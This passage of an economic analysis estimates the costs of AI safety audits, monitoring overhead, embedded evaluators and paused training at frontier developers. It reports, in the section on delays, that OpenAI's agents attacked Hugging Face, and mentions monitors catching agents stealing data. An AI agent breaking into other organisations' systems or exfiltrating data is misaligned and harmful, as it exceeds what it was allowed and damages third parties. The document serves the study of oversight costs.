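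The figures in the two audit rows would fall by more than half if development took the same share of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter as in the first half. An outside audit would have to cost over a hundred times Brundage and colleagues' estimate to reach 1 percent of Anthropic's spending on development computing.

The $78.5 million in the last row would pay for less than eight hours of the two companies' computing. There are other evaluators besides METR and AVERI. These two also don't need to match the developers' budgets, because examining a model takes far less computing than building one. The gap matters more when an evaluator wants to repeat an expensive experiment or hire someone a developer also wants.

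### A $10 billion inference bill

If a developer spent $10 billion a year on customer inference, Anthropic's current screening for weapons requests would add about 1 percent, or $100 million. That is more than METR and AVERI had raised together, and at least four times the estimated yearly cost of placing six evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. Anthropic's first system, with 23.7 percent overhead, would add $2.37 billion.

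OpenAI's 20 percent doesn't apply to this kind of bill, though it would come to $2 billion if it did. A spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, because the model has to attempt each task before it can receive a reward. A developer can therefore have a large inference bill for internal work as well as for customers.

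The same overhead is smaller as a share of a developer's total computing. Serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. A 23.7 percent overhead on that part would raise the total by about 6 percent, and a 1 percent overhead would raise it by about a quarter of a percent.

The effect on profit is larger than those shares suggest. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, so the older system would cost another 3.5 cents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. The older system would consume almost a quarter of that margin. The current one would cost about 0.15 cents per dollar of revenue.

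Monitoring costs even more when chips are scarce. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, so a chip that runs a monitor can't serve another customer. With a fixed number of chips and a monitoring overhead of 23.7 percent, a company can serve 19 percent fewer requests. The lost sales could be worth several times the monitor's computing bill, unless the company raised its prices.

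### Safety's share of the budget

Developers publish little about how much of their computing or staff they devote to safety. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls mostly under research and development, and the company doesn't disclose how it decides how much to spend on each kind of work.

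In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team the following May. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

A developer that published the share of its resources spent on safety would also need to define what counts as safety, because some of the work has commercial benefits too. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a monitor that catches an agent stealing data protects the company's own secrets as well as the public. Two developers doing the same work could report very different shares, so a figure for one activity with a stated scope, such as OpenAI's 20 percent, is more useful than a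 total for "safety".

Public institutes have small budgets compared with what AI developers spend on computing. AISI put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025, or about $90 million, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, AISI's yearly budget would cover less than a day of Anthropic's computing, and the American institute's would cover just over two hours. Both budgets may have changed since, but only an enormous increase would alter the comparison.

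### Delays and paused training

Waiting for an audit can cost much more than the audit fee. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

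Anthropic's accounts can be used to estimate what a pause might cost a company of its size. If development used two thirds of its computing in the third quarter, as in the first half, that came to about $72 million a day. A two-week pause that left a fifth of that computing idle would waste about $200 million. The waste could be much smaller, because Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and could use some of the idle chips to serve customers waiting for capacity.

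The other cost is the profit lost when a model is released late. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If a new model raised that by 10 percent (an invented figure) and the company kept 85 cents of each extra dollar after serving costs, each day of delay would cost nearly $16 million, about as much as 16 level 2 audits at $1 million each. The developer should therefore care much more about how long an audit takes than about the fee. It would gladly pay double to finish a day earlier, provided the faster audit didn't miss more problems. Starting the audit during training, as embedded evaluators can, avoids some of the delay.

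A delay is a cost of auditing only if the audit caused it, as when a finished model waits three weeks because the auditors are busy. If a company stops training because its agents have broken into another company, the pause is a result of that failure. Charging such pauses to the audit budget would make auditing look more expensive whenever it found something serious.

A delay also costs more if competitors keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company downplays its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so it may understate what the company would do. Still, treating the two commitments differently makes commercial sense when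 a team of evaluators costs a few million dollars a year and a few weeks' delay could cost hundreds of millions.

When monitoring slows responses, users lose time that doesn't appear in developers' accounts. If a monitor adds half a second to each of 100 million exchanges a day, users wait about 13,900 extra hours a day. At an illustrative $20 an hour, that time is worth about $101 million a year, about the same as the 1 percent overhead on the $10 billion bill. Many users wouldn't notice half a second, and a monitor that reads the answer as the model writes it may add less.

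### Small developers and academic groups

The price of an audit doesn't fall in proportion to the developer's size. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. A $1 million audit would equal 0.7 percent of MiniMax's spending and 0.5 percent of Z.ai's, and MiniMax's percentage would be more than 80 times Anthropic's. Both companies could probably still afford it. The same audit would add 20 percent to the costs of a start-up that spends $5 million on computing, and a university group with a $500,000 grant would spend 60 percent of it on the cheapest level 1 audit.

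A model built on a small budget can still be harmful. A developer can save much of the cost of experiments by copying what has worked elsewhere, or by training its model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Exempting developers below a certain spending level would spare them the cost of audits, but it could also miss a capable model that was cheap to build. A small developer would still spend much less if its model were first tested for what it can do, and fully audited only if the results were worrying.

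Academic groups also pay a lot to test other people's models. The agent study by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $40,000, which is what Anthropic spent on computing about every 30 seconds in the third quarter. Free access to the models would remove most of that cost, but the researchers would depend on the developers, as METR does.

### Low cost and possible harm

Supporters of audits can argue that even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the expense. In the earlier example of a disaster that costs $50 billion, six embedded evaluators who together cost $3 million a year would be worth the money if they lowered the yearly probability by 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000. The argument weakens as spending rises. Screening that costs $100 million would have to lower the probability by 0.2 points, and an overhead of $2.37 billion would have to lower it by 4.7 points, which is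 impossible if the yearly risk is only 1 percent.

Smaller failures can also be expensive enough to justify auditing. METR and Redwood Research's three-week review of OpenAI's agent monitoring cost an estimated $42,000 to $72,000. Based on expert estimates of the Hugging Face investigation's computing cost, such a review would pay for itself if it had a 0.3 to 2 percent chance of preventing one such incident. This calculation excludes the paused training and the harm to Hugging Face, so the real threshold is lower.

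The reduction in probability is the weak point, because an audit that finds nothing useful is a waste of money however little it costs. The complaints about OpenAI's embedded evaluators concern their limited access, not their price. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what evaluators are missing. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

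An audit's share of a developer's spending can also change while the audit stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed-price audit would fall by three quarters each year relative to that spending, even though the audit would be just as thorough.

Fixing the share by law would create the opposite problem: more money than the available auditors could use well. One percent of Anthropic's current computing bill is about $400 million a year, enough to pay for 650 to 1,090 evaluators at the estimated cost per person of METR's team. So few qualified people are available that most of the money would have to go to computing, training new auditors or work that adds little. A regulator would learn more by planting known faults and comparing how much different audits cost per fault found.
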